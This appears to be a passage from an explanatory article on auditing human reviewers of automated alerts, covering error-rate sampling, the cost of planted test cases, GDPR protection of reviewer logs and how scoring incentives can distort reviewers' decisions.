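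- audits its decision logs periodically, and has independent outsiders audit the system and the reviewers' role
- analyses a sample of the logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, with different kinds of outcome in the sample.

The error detection rate is the most valuable of these, but the checklist doesn't explain how to measure it. An organisation can count the errors its reviewers detected, but it needs planted cases or second reviews to estimate how many they missed. Several of the other indicators are as ambiguous as a low override rate. DLA Piper notes that a high override rate may point to a poor system, inadequate training or a confusing screen. A short reaction time can mean that a reviewer is skilled or that they are responding without thinking.

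A fixed percentage is also a poor way to choose a sample, because the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of cases. Ten per cent of 980 confirmed alerts is 98, and even if none of those is wrong, the error rate could still be about 3%. Ten per cent of 20 is only two cases, a sample that is almost worthless. A small organisation should have someone re-examine every confirmed alert. Even if all 20 are correct, the error rate in future cases could be as high as 14%, so the organisation should add up its results from year to year.

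### The cost of measuring reviewers

For the log-in team, 200 second reviews and 50 planted cases every three months would take about 21 hours at five minutes each, or just over 1% of the roughly 1,800 hours the team has for reviews in that period. Building believable cases and settling disagreements would take longer, perhaps several times as long. That is still not much time to spend finding out that 29% of blocks are wrong, but it may be too much for a club that checks four faces a month. AS 2201 requires more evidence where a failure would do more harm, so by the same principle a loyalty scheme could test its reviews less often than a bank.

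Measuring reviews also creates records that can show how long each reviewer looked at a case, which answers they changed and which tests they failed. These records are personal data, so the GDPR protects the reviewers as well as the customers. Screen captures add to the customers' risk because they preserve bank details and travel plans that the organisation might otherwise have deleted.

An organisation still needs to know who made each decision, because the ICO wants it to be able to re-review or overturn the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer. The log can identify each reviewer by a code, with the key held by a few people outside the team's line management. Managers would normally see only the team's results. The organisation can delete the copies of screens once the time for appeals has passed and keep the anonymous totals.

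Scores can also change how people work. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their hit rates, and in the EU an officer who falls below the minimum must take extra training. At a review checkpoint, a bonus for rejecting planted false alerts would encourage reviewers to clear thieves, and a penalty for missing planted thefts would encourage them to lock out customers. Reviewers who fear for their jobs also have more reason to learn to recognise the tests. The organisation can reduce these problems by telling reviewers that it plants cases, showing them the right answer soon after each one, and checking the screen, workload and data for faults first when results are poor. If one person keeps failing, a longer set of test cases in a training session is a fairer basis for judging them than the few they met in the queue.
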